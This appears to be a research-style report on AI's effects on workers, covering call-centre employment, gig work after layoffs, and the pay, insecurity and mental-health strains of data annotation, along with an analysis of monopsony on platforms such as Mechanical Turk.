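Manning and Aguirre examined how many of the workers now exposed to AI resemble those who recovered from past job losses, using 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. They scored each occupation's capacity to adapt on its workers' accessible savings, how well their skills transfer to other occupations (giving more weight to growing ones), the population density of the places where they work, and how many of them are 55 or older. They then compared that score with the occupation's exposure to AI.

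Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million, or 71%, are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Many are managers and professionals. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that are both in the most exposed quarter and in the quarter least able to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. The kind of office work that absorbed people who would otherwise have become telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s therefore now has the largest concentration of workers who would struggle if AI displaced them.

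The score predicts who would cope with displacement, but it isn't based on what happened to displaced workers. It assigns every worker the average of their occupation, so a secretary with large savings and one with none get the same score. It also rates older workers as more vulnerable, while the fall in employment in US payroll data is among people aged 22 to 25. Manning and Aguirre say the patterns remain largely the same in versions that include the share of workers under 25. Even so, being rated "well placed to adapt" may mean little for a new graduate who has no job to lose, no savings and no experience to transfer.

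Savings are the part of the score most relevant to gig and annotation work. People with money in the bank can spend longer looking for a job, while people without it are more likely to take the first one available, which is often work that requires only a phone and a car, or a laptop and a passed test. But savings seem to protect living standards more than they raise pay in the next job. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not lead to noticeably higher wages. There is better evidence that savings help people find secure jobs. Another study found that displacement made workers 19% less likely to hold a permanent job within a year and 12% less likely after five years, with much smaller effects for people who had received a lump sum.

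Song and colleagues' gloomier results don't contradict this, because the two studies measure different things. Manning and Aguirre find that most exposed workers have the means to cope. Song and colleagues describe the moves that people from declining occupations made, and their estimates are for a worker without a degree. A software engineer and a data entry clerk can both be highly exposed to AI, but we can infer little about the clerk's prospects from the engineer's.

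### Call centres

Customer service is probably the best place to look for large-scale displacement, because answering routine questions is what chatbots do most directly. Call-centre companies are planning for it. TP, one of the largest, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and other cost cuts, and the head of TaskUs, a competitor, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%.

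Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, describes both plans in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The report estimates that the world's call centres now employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. This gap is better evidence of an effect of AI than the fall alone, because a general slump in office hiring would have affected both.

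Revelio also found that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who moved to other jobs in these middle-income countries reached technical support, customer success (looking after existing business clients) or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half ended up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Most of the better-paid office jobs nearby were growing, but call-centre workers seldom got them.

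Revelio's data is about as close as the evidence comes to showing the downgrading that critics describe. But call centres lose many staff in ordinary years, and Revelio's movers include people who quit as well as people whose jobs disappeared. Blaming AI for the poor jobs they moved into would require evidence that leavers did better before chatbots arrived. The half who took other service, sales and office jobs may include a few annotators, since some outsourcing firms sell both customer service and data work, but the headline figures do not count them separately.

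In the Philippines, which overtook India as the largest call-centre employer about 15 years ago, contact centres and related outsourcing still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, taking the total to 1.68 million, according to the industry association. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an explanation from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. He argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them, just as Victorian industry burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently. Slok adds that between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

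The unemployment figures are weak support. The period begins in a pandemic year, so some of the fall is recovery. Where few people can afford to be unemployed, Slok's measure would also miss moves to worse jobs, which are what the downgrading claim predicts.

The employment growth is harder to dismiss. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cautions only that hiring might have been even stronger without AI. He cites research in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every Filipino agent had become 15% more productive in 2025, the number of issues would have had to rise by about 19% to support the 3.7% increase in jobs. Demand may have grown that quickly in a single year, but it seems more likely to me that most agents are not yet getting that much help from AI.

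The global fall and the Philippine growth can both be real. Call-centre workers in the Philippines earn roughly $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States, so part of what looks like automation in rich countries may be companies moving calls to lower-paid staff abroad, possibly with AI help. The Philippine growth may slow. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at best 2.14 million, which Punongbayan regards as partly a correction of unrealistic hopes, and US politicians are considering measures to keep call centres at home.

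### Gig work as a stopgap

Gig work is easier to study than annotation because the big platforms arrived in different cities at different times. Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2021), in *Gig Labor*, used the spread of the ride-hailing company Uber across about 120 US urban areas between 2012 and 2016. They had records of layoffs, unemployment benefits and personal credit, but Uber does not reveal who drives for it. So they relied on its rule that a driver's car must be less than 15 years old, and made three comparisons:

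1. They compared each worker's finances before and after a layoff.
2. They compared that change in places where Uber had arrived with the change in places where it had not.
3. They compared people whose cars were new enough for Uber with people whose cars were too old.

Any other change in a city around the time Uber arrived should have affected owners of 14-year-old and 16-year-old cars about equally. The difference left after the third comparison is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of being able to drive for Uber.

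Laid-off workers who had the option of driving for Uber were 3.8% less likely to receive unemployment benefits. They also owed $789 less, or 1.2% of the average person's debt, and were 3.8% less likely to fall behind on payments. Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* puts the reduction in missed payments at about 4.9%, based on the version of the study published in 2025. These are averages over everyone with a suitable car, most of whom probably never drove for Uber, so the effect on those who did must be larger. The study also can't show how many laid-off workers became drivers.

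Driving seems to have been temporary for most of these workers. Fos and colleagues found that the effects remained among people who were back in a formal job at another firm within 12 months, and among people in richer neighbourhoods, who are unlikely to see driving as a career. The effects were also stronger in states with less generous unemployment benefits. This could mean that Uber helped people whom the state insured badly, but also that some of them drove because their benefits were too low to live on. The fall in benefit claims would save about $1.5 billion a year in public money if ride-hailing were available everywhere, but part of that saving is income that drivers gave up.

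Gig work taken as a stopgap can leave people worse off if they stay too long. Emilie Jackson's 2019 study of US tax records, as Fos and colleagues summarise it, found that access to gig work raised the income of people on unemployment benefits in the first year but left it below the expected level in years two to four. The suggested explanation is that some of them stopped looking for a conventional job. As an invented example, suppose driving is a laid-off worker's best option when she signs up, and it brings her $6,000 more in the first year than she would otherwise have had. If she then earns $2,500 a year less than expected for three years, she ends up $1,500 behind.

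The two studies are fairly consistent. People who return to a regular job within a year get through the gap with less debt, and the later losses presumably fall on those who don't return. Neither study concerns AI, and both cover layoffs from before chatbots. They show that some people who lose their jobs turn to gig work, with results that can be good in the short run and bad in the longer run.

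Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, counted the Americans who received a tax form from any of more than 90 labour platforms. The number rose from 1.9 million in 2019 to between 5.6 million and 5.8 million in 2023. Some of that growth may only reflect reporting rules. Ride-hailing platforms had stopped sending forms to drivers who earned under $20,000, while delivery platforms sent them to anyone who earned $600 or more, so a driver who switched to delivery could appear in the data for the first time.

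Roughly four-fifths of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic closed restaurants and people ordered deliveries. After 2021, growth returned to about its pre-pandemic pace. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI chatbots cannot have caused the surge. The figures stop in 2023, too early to tell whether AI has since pushed more people onto the platforms.

The pandemic shows how job loss leads people into gig work. In industries where more employees claimed unemployment benefits in 2020, more employees also started platform work in 2020 and 2021. Young workers, who claimed at the highest rates, were the most likely to start. But the typical gig worker in these data has a job and delivers meals for extra money, and only a minority depend on the platforms for a living. Before the pandemic, around 85% of platform workers also had a regular job, and most still earn small amounts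 on the platforms. Garin and colleagues also find high turnover, with 1.2 million people who had platform income in 2020 earning none in 2021.

### Laid-off professionals in annotation

In 2026 several publications described professionals who had lost work and were now training AI. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes at length from one such account, by The Verge and New York Magazine. The account begins with a woman it calls Katya, who had struggled as a freelance journalist and gone to graduate school. She moved into content marketing for its stability but found that AI had automated much of the work. She then answered a copywriting advertisement that turned out to be recruitment for Mercor, which pays professionals to produce training data.

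*Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's interviews with three Mercor contractors. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in a 2024 layoff, now critiques AI-generated news articles. Katie Williams, a video editor, captions and rates video clips, and told the Journal she jokes that she is training AI to take her job someday. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, does the work to supplement her income.

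Of these four people, only Katya clearly lost work to AI and then went into annotation. Valdes-Dapena was laid off, but nothing in the account links the layoff to AI. Williams may have lost work or may just have needed more of it, and Kubik still has a profession. One clear case in four is weak support for the claim that automation pushes workers into annotation, especially since the articles are about people training their replacements and journalists choose the most striking cases they can find.

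The accounts are better evidence about recruitment. Annotation companies now want people with professional experience, because AI developers pay for detailed judgements of what makes a good legal memo or advertisement, and a weak job market makes such people cheaper to hire. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, reported in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%. It launched a programme that year to connect its job seekers with AI training work. So a company whose own data show a shortage of entry-level jobs is directing some of the people affected into annotation. The payroll studies have not settled whether AI caused the shortage.

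The companies' own numbers are of little use for counting displaced workers. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, which appears to count everyone registered with it. Neither company reports what work these people did before or why they stopped doing it.

A search found no studies measuring the share of displaced workers who go into annotation, and no survey showing the share of annotators who had previously lost a job to AI. One share can be large while the other is tiny. If AI displaced 100,000 people in a country with 5,000 annotators, and 2,000 of the annotators came from that group, then 40% of annotators would be displaced workers but only 2% of displaced workers would be annotators. A reporter interviewing those annotators would often meet displaced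 professionals, even though very few of the 100,000 had gone into annotation.

Existing statistics are poorly suited to measuring either share. Song and colleagues sort jobs by the 2010 Census list of occupations, which has no category for data annotation, so anyone who moved into it is counted under another occupation. Tax records are more promising. Garin and colleagues already link platform income to the industry of a person's earlier employer, and applying the same method only to annotation platforms would show which industries American annotators come from. It would not show why they left, and it would miss the workers in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere who do much of the labelling. Research on those workers would first need to establish whether they had held office jobs.

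## Pay, hours, security and health in annotation work

Annotation projects usually pass through two or three companies before they reach annotators. Each company contracts only with the next, so annotators rarely deal with the AI developer that ordered the data, and many don't know which developer it is.

### One project from developer to worker

Katya, the former content marketer who ended up at Mercor, worked on such a project. The steps below come from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Verge and New York Magazine's feature about her.

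1. An AI developer ordered training data from Mercor. Developers can check computer code by running it, but there is no such test for an advertisement or a financial analysis, so they pay professionals to write down what counts as good work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of Mercor. Katya's managers called hers only "the client".
2. A recruitment company, Crossing Hurdles, advertised copywriting work on LinkedIn from $45 an hour and sent applicants to Mercor's website.
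3. Mercor interviewed Katya through an AI voice called Melvin. A few weeks later it offered her work, on condition that she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.
4. She joined several hundred people in a group chat. They wrote questions that chatbot users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours.
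5. Other workers further along the chain checked the results.
6. Two days after Katya started, the project paused. A few days later, a supervisor told everyone that it was over.

Katya had enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, and she had been counting on it to save the first and last months' rent on a flat. Her contract was with Mercor, and Mercor's was with the developer, so the developer could stop buying annotation work without dismissing anyone. Nobody had told her who the client was or what the data was for, so she couldn't judge how long the project would last. When Mercor offered her another job, the induction call began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. She worked until she had to sleep, in case this project vanished like the first.

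Lower-paid annotation work can pass through more intermediaries. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise whose clients include HP and Oracle, gives annotation work to refugees and people living in conflict zones. Outside Bulgaria, it passes projects to charities and small businesses, which distribute them to annotators, most of them in Syria. In *Who Powers AI?*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) assessed the company for Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores employers on how they treat workers. Humans in the Loop had a minimum rate of €4 an hour, but bank fees, currency conversion and taxes reduced what workers received. The company's audit then found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40%, which would leave them with €2.40 an hour. It now caps its partners' deductions at 10% and tells workers about the deduction before a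 project starts.

Payment delays also add up as money passes through intermediaries. In *Data Work in Egypt*, most respondents had used Microsoft's internal platform, which reaches workers through vendors such as Clickworker. One respondent explained that Clickworker holds the money for 39 days, then sends it to PayPal, where it stays until the start of the next month before moving to a bank card. Another 120 people had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get money that platforms owed them.

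Employees of outsourcing firms at least know who pays them. Fairwork (2025) studied the Philippine centre of Appen, an annotation company whose clients include Amazon and Nvidia. About 1,400 people worked there in September 2024. Their contracts are with Appen and comply with Philippine law, but they last only as long as the client's project and give no end date. One worker said managers tell anyone who finds the workload too heavy that "the client is the client; they pay us."

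These chains are hard for outsiders to trace. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms that do annotation or content moderation. Of these, 94% did at least some of the work in poorer countries, and 80% did all of it there. The researchers could seldom identify the clients because the firms treat that information as confidential.

### The two tiers

General annotators label images, rate search results or compare chatbot answers, and anyone who passes a short test can usually start. Experts write and grade material in their own profession. Average pay was $1.22 an hour in the Egyptian survey, and median pay was $15 in the Communications Workers of America's US survey. Expert pay starts at around $45, the rate Katya saw advertised. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pay some bankers, lawyers,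 engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. The highest rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), for civil rights attorneys, is more than 300 times the Egyptian average.

Nieman Lab interviewed a journalist named McCanna who was earning about $35 an hour on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators, while she looked for a staff writing job. She had been working there close to full-time for a couple of months, and it had become her main source of income.

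Advertised rates are a poor guide to what experts earn. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors just over $4 million a day in total, which is about $133 each, or three hours' pay at $45 an hour. Most of them must therefore work part-time or irregularly, or earn less than the advertisements suggest. According to an extract from the Verge feature on Longreads, people can make decent money if they are fast and lucky, have the right expertise, and meet each platform's productivity measures.

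Rates can also fall at short notice. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended a project for Meta, codenamed Musen, in November 2025. More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, and several said they had recently heard it would run until the end of the year. In an email, Mercor cited "project scope changes". Contractors then received offers of similar work at lower pay. Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say which part. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins quotes a worker explaining why they put up with this: "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing."

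Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who turned to AI training when television work became scarce, wrote in an essay excerpted on Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Fowler and Katya are individual cases, and people who had a steady year at Mercor are less likely to write about it. But Musen involved thousands of people, so sudden endings affect more than a few contractors.

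The lower tier may be shrinking as AI developers look for more specialised data. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) cites posts on Outlier's Spanish-language message board, where annotators kept asking when new tasks would appear. Scale AI laid off hundreds of its own staff in 2025, and its chief executive cited changes in demand. But TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that the company had also been losing customers since Meta invested in it. Tasks may have become scarce on Outlier because AI developers needed fewer general annotators, or because Meta's competitors took their business elsewhere.

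### Who answered the surveys

Seven surveys cover annotators' working conditions. None has a representative sample of a country's annotators, and the organisations behind them range from a trade union to the companies that buy the work.

Workers' organisations helped run two of them. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on 57 responses from Kenya. WageIndicator, which collects pay data worldwide, designed the survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group with 1,100 members. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. Respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. Meta had just ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs, so respondents had more reason than usual to worry about the future. The write-up does not list a funder. WageIndicator created the Living Tariff, the measure of decent pay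 used in the survey, so it has some interest in showing that the measure is needed.

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity ran the US survey of 160 data workers. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part. The union would like to represent more of the people it surveyed, and people with complaints are probably more willing to answer a union's questions. Both are reasons to expect the results to look somewhat worse than the typical US data worker's experience.

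Fairwork's two assessments may instead make conditions look better than is typical, because both companies agreed to take part, which the worst employers are less likely to do. At Appen, 129 people, or about 9% of the workforce, answered the survey, and 14 gave interviews. Managers emailed the invitation to all staff and put it on notice boards, although respondents gave their contact details directly to the researchers and never used a work email address. At Humans in the Loop, which has about 125 active workers in a typical quarter, 19 answered the survey and six gave interviews. The company and its partners circulated the invitation, and the researchers could not reach workers at some partners.

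Fairwork scores companies out of 10 and gives a point only when it has evidence that the company meets a standard. Companies can change their policies during the assessment. Appen made 15 changes and scored 4, and Humans in the Loop made 14 and scored 6, so workers at either company in early 2024 had worse conditions than its score suggests.

In 2024, the Egyptian researchers posted their survey as a paid task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker and got 639 complete responses. This works well for reaching people who are otherwise hard to find, but it misses annotators in offices and anyone who has given up on the platforms. It also favours people who accept small tasks. The researchers do not name their funders.

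Mushro's study of women annotators in Latin America is by far the weakest of the seven as evidence. Mushro found the 30 respondents through online platforms and messaging groups, and participants passed the survey on to people they knew. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses annotators. The paper reports that 68.8% of respondents were women and 71.4% had two or more jobs. Neither figure is possible with 30 people (20 out of 30 is 66.7%, 21 is 70% and 22 is 73.3%), so each must be based on some other number of answers.

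Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) has the most reliable survey sample. The consultancy Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of US annotators on Outlier in October 2025 and kept 914 responses after quality checks. Random selection avoids the problem of recruiting through friends or a union, though the report gives no response rate. But Oxford Economics prepared the questions in consultation with Scale AI, which published the results. The published answers cover why people annotate, what they use the money for and how they value flexible hours. They don't cover how much annotators earn or whether they have ever lost access to work, which are the two questions critics care about most.

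### Earnings

The surveys differ most on pay, partly because they measure it in different ways.

| Survey | Pay | Compared with local standards |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, WageIndicator | About $200 in the previous month from the main platform or firm | Most reach the minimum wage for similar jobs, but few men and no women reach the Living Tariff |
| Philippines, Fairwork | $278 a month at Appen, before tax | Basic pay about 15% above the regional minimum, with no proof of a living wage |
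| Mainly Syria and Bulgaria, Alyanak and colleagues | At least €5 an hour at Humans in the Loop since March 2025 | Above a living wage in every country where the company operates |
| Egypt, *Data Work in Egypt* | $1.22 an hour and $59 a month | Above the average hourly wage, but under half the monthly minimum wage |
| United States, Communications Workers of America | Median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | A quarter of respondents receive public assistance |

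In Egypt, monthly pay was low despite the hourly rate because respondents averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. At 40 hours a week, $1.22 an hour would come to about $211 a month, well above the minimum wage of $147. Nearly half had another job, so some may not have wanted more hours, but many probably did, since three in four said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

Kenyan women in the survey earned an average of 21,850 shillings in the previous month, against 26,107 for men. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, sees a gender pay gap in the industry, but the survey is weak evidence for one because these averages don't account for hours, and some of the men worked very long ones. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of women reached the minimum wage for similar work, compared with 72% of men. With 57 respondents, a handful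 of people could account for either difference.

Whether Appen pays a living wage depends on whether one worker's wage should cover a whole family's needs. Fairwork used a figure from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group. Appen's managers argued that the figure covers a whole family, which may have more than one earner. IBON replied that nobody can know how many earners each family has, so the figure should apply to each worker, and Fairwork followed its advice. The pay seems tight on either reading, since 57% of the workers who responded said they worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs, and only 5% said they never did.

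The US figure of $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year only if a worker is paid for 29 hours every week. In the survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Scale AI's respondents often depended less on annotation, since 23% also had a full-time job and more than half annotated for under 20 hours a week. Even so, 87% used some of the money for rising living costs or regular bills, and 31% used it for medical expenses.

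Workers at Appen and most of those in the Kenyan survey earn more than the legal minimum. The more common problem is that pay at or somewhat above the minimum doesn't cover what people need, especially when they have to provide their own electricity, internet connection and insurance. Humans in the Loop is the exception, but its pay covered workers' needs only after it raised its minimum rate during the assessment.

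### Security

The surveys that asked about insecurity largely agree, although workers' organisations, academics and an author from an annotation company ran them in different countries. Nine in ten Kenyan respondents were worried about their future. In Latin America, half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently, and the women complained of too little work as well as low pay. In the US survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Unpaid waiting affects hourly pay, and someone who spends hours waiting also can't predict next week's income.

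The largest group of Egyptian respondents had an income volatility above 100%, meaning that the typical swing in their monthly earnings was larger than their average monthly earnings. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted months without a reported figure as zero, but even allowing for that, few respondents had stable earnings.

Employment contracts only partly reduce this insecurity. When an Appen client has no work, the company puts staff on "mandatory time off", without pay or benefits. Managers told Fairwork that it usually lasts no more than a week, but Marites, a 34-year-old who has worked there on and off for nearly six years, described spells of several months. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had been at Appen for three years or more, but the company doesn't offer them permanent contracts. Philippine law entitles staff there to paid leave only after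 a year, and workers reported making up sick days on their rest days.

The OECD's measure of security would also miss the loss from unpaid leave of this kind. Suppose an annotator at a firm like Appen spends one month of every year on unpaid leave. She loses about 8% of her yearly earnings, more than the 5.6% at risk for the worker in the earlier example, who faced unemployment with some insurance. But if official surveys record her as employed throughout, her measured risk is zero.

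The expert tier is no more secure, as Katya's and Fowler's experiences suggest. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their work after using AI tools to do it. The rule is understandable, because the developer is paying for human judgement. But a contractor who earns $100 an hour can lose their account, and that income, over one accusation.

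Scale AI's report estimates that the industry supported nearly 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the US in 2024 but only about 9,000 full-time jobs, or about 22 people earning something from annotation for each full-time job. A fair number of Outlier's annotators already have a salary, so insecure work matters less to them. It matters much more to the 16% whose only other work was freelance and who were looking for a job, and to people like McCanna who live on the platform's income.

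### Working environment

Several of the surveys found the kinds of heavy demands that the OECD counts towards job strain. Some Kenyan men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week, which is over the OECD's threshold of 50 even without unpaid work. Women reported an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. Six in ten of all respondents found the work mentally exhausting. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, said that low pay forces some people to work so much that they sit for 16 or 18 hours a day and develop back pain.

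At Appen, shifts don't exceed eight hours, but one in five respondents struggled to meet their targets, and supervisors reprimanded those who missed them. Workers described headaches, blurred vision and back pain. On some projects, software counts only active time towards the target, and workers told Fairwork they were afraid to take their full breaks. The centre also has some of the resources the OECD looks for. Several interviewees called their managers supportive, and Fairwork awarded both of its points for fair management, although Carlos, a 37-year-old annotator, had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. Those points mostly depend on whether a company has policies such as an appeals process, so a company can earn them even if some managers ignore the policies.

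In the union's survey of US workers, 87% also said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. More than half of those with a set time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

In Scale AI's results, 93% of Outlier's annotators said that being able to set their own hours drew them to the work. Mushro disputes that annotators have much choice about hours, and describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who logs in at 4 a.m. because the tasks can be gone 15 minutes later. Both accounts can be true. Someone with another income can annotate when it suits them and ignore the platform when there is no work, but someone who needs the money has to be there when tasks appear. The flexibility therefore mostly benefits those who depend least on the job. Flexible hours also don't give annotators control over the order and method of their tasks, which is what the OECD's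 questions cover.

Annotators disagree about prospects as well. On Outlier, 64% thought the work offered good opportunities for progression, and 75% hoped to use the skills in a future AI or technology job. Mwaura, who has done annotation work for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience and that his only options are in data labelling and AI. He is describing what has happened to him, while the Outlier figures describe hopes. But the two groups also have different qualifications and job markets, so the hopes of some US annotators may turn out to be justified.

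### Disturbing material

Some annotators have to look at violence and abuse when they train AI systems to recognise or refuse harmful requests. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a website's rules, see the most of it. Mushro quotes a legal complaint against Scale AI alleging that one reviewer had to look at material about suicide, child abuse and bestiality and mark each item "Safe" or "Unsafe".

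GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government, links repeated exposure to such material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress. It draws on earlier research and on consultations in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa with people involved in labour, advocacy, research and journalism. Such consultations can reveal problems in the work, but they can't show how common the illnesses are among moderators or annotators.

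Workers don't always describe the effect of graphic content as an illness. One moderator at Appen told Fairwork that graphic content had come to seem normal and that "The harm appears in dreams, normal conversation, [and] chores". Another said it was hard at first but people got used to it. This may mean that the distress fades or that workers stop noticing a change in themselves, and two comments aren't enough to tell which.

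Employers can reduce workers' exposure to disturbing material. Humans in the Loop refuses military and weapons projects, and its clients must agree not to show workers violent or overtly sexual images unless the workers explicitly consent. Appen introduced ten extra days of paid leave a year for moderators, regular mental health check-ins, and a tool that blurs images. But moderators have to remove the blur when they can't otherwise judge an image, and many workers felt they had little real choice about accepting such assignments.

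Appen's counselling ends two weeks after a moderator leaves, while UNI Global, an international federation of trade unions, recommends at least 24 months. Two weeks seems very short when moderators say the images stay with them outside working hours. Former workers may also find it hard to talk about what they saw. According to GIZ, non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking redress.

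## Why pay for annotation and gig work stays low

Unpaid time makes a platform worker's effective hourly pay lower than the posted rate. Fairwork (2023) surveyed 250 people on five platforms that offer small annotation tasks. Respondents spent an average of 23 hours and 30 minutes a week on the platforms, and 6 hours and 18 minutes of that, or 26.8%, was unpaid. They spent most of the unpaid time looking for jobs, taking qualification tests and applying for work.

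### From a posted rate to effective hourly pay

Suppose a platform posts a rate of $5 an hour, and a worker's week matches the Fairwork average:

1. She earns $5 for each of her 17.2 paid hours, or $86.
2. She worked 23.5 hours in all, so her effective hourly pay is $3.66.
3. Transfer fees and a poor exchange rate take 5% of the $86, and she spends $6 a week on electricity and her internet connection.
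4. That leaves her with $75.70, or $3.22 an hour.

The costs in step 3 are invented, but workers report similar ones. The freelance platform Fiverr keeps 20% of each sale, and a Spanish illustrator told Fairwork that she often lost more when the site converted her dollars into euros. One respondent in *Data Work in Egypt* paid 120 Egyptian pounds, about $2.50, for a post office card because the banks they contacted no longer dealt with PayPal. Fixed costs like this take a larger share of small earnings, and nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month.

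Unpaid time is not the main reason for low pay, though. Fairwork's respondents made $50.30 a week, or about $2.15 for each hour they worked. If they had been paid for all their hours at the rate they got for paid ones, they would have made about $2.92 an hour, which is over a third more but still very little in most rich countries. The respondents lived in 51 countries with very different living costs, and Fairwork warns that its sample is not representative. The sample also left out workers with less than a month on the platform, who probably spend more time on tests.

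### How a buyer can pay less than the work is worth

Rates may be low because the work is worth little to the buyer, or because the buyer has the power to pay people less than they add to output, since few would leave if pay fell. Economists call this power monopsony and measure it with the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for a buyer when that buyer changes its pay by 1%. For example, *e* is 4 if a 1% cut drives away 4% of workers, and 0.1 if it takes a 10% cut to drive away 1%.

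Let *w* be hourly pay, and let MRP (marginal revenue product) be what an hour of a worker's time adds to the buyer's revenue. The most profitable rate follows from four steps:

1. Raising pay by 1% adds 1% to the cost of the workers the buyer already has, since everyone doing the task gets the new rate.
2. The higher rate attracts *e*% more workers, and the buyer gains MRP − *w* on each hour they work.
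3. The buyer stops raising pay when the gain only just covers the cost, which happens when *w* = *e* × (MRP − *w*).
4. Rearranging gives *w* = MRP × *e*/(1 + *e*).

For a worker who adds $10 of value an hour, an *e* of 4 gives hourly pay of $8.00 and an *e* of 0.1 gives 91 cents. The formula assumes the buyer pays everyone the same rate. A buyer who can set lower rates for people with poor alternatives may pay them even less.

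### The Mechanical Turk experiments

In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated *e* for Amazon Mechanical Turk, where buyers post small tasks at a fixed price. They reanalysed five experiments that had randomly varied pay, mostly for other purposes.

Three of the experiments tested how well higher pay attracts workers. The researchers posted an ordinary task and asked people whether they wanted to hear about more work. They randomly split those who said yes into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different price that only it could see. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at three cents, 351 at four cents and 371 at five. Raising the price by two-thirds brought in only about 4% more workers. In another experiment, which asked for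 uses of a brick, 52% of people did the task for nothing and 69% did it for 25 cents.

The other two experiments tested whether people who had finished one task would do more of the same for a random bonus. The tasks were transcribing Tagalog translations of Adam Smith and tagging pages of the 1850 US census. Elasticities were about 0.06 for attracting workers and between 0.05 and 0.23 for keeping them. The average across all five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14.

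Dube and colleagues also collected records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They used machine learning to predict each batch's price and fill time from its description and other details. Batches that paid 10% more than predicted filled only about 0.8% faster. In VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets*, the researchers estimate that a buyer who cut pay by 10% would lose only around 1% of willing workers.

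The study concludes that workers receive less than 20% of the value they produce if buyers fully use their power to set pay. The simple formula gives 9% when the labor supply elasticity, which measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay, is 0.1. The study's model differs from that formula by treating attracting workers and keeping them as separate decisions.

### Why the estimate may not describe the whole market

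The experiments are good evidence that individual buyers on Mechanical Turk can cut pay without losing many workers. The 20% figure is much less certain, because nobody has measured what a label adds to a buyer's revenue. Buyers may also set pay less carefully than the formula assumes. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) finds that pay clusters at round numbers, online and elsewhere, and that employers' imprecision explains this better than workers' preference for round numbers. Such imprecision can raise pay, as when a buyer offers ten cents although six would do. But employers can be this careless without losing much profit mainly where workers barely react to pay, so the clustering also fits monopsony.

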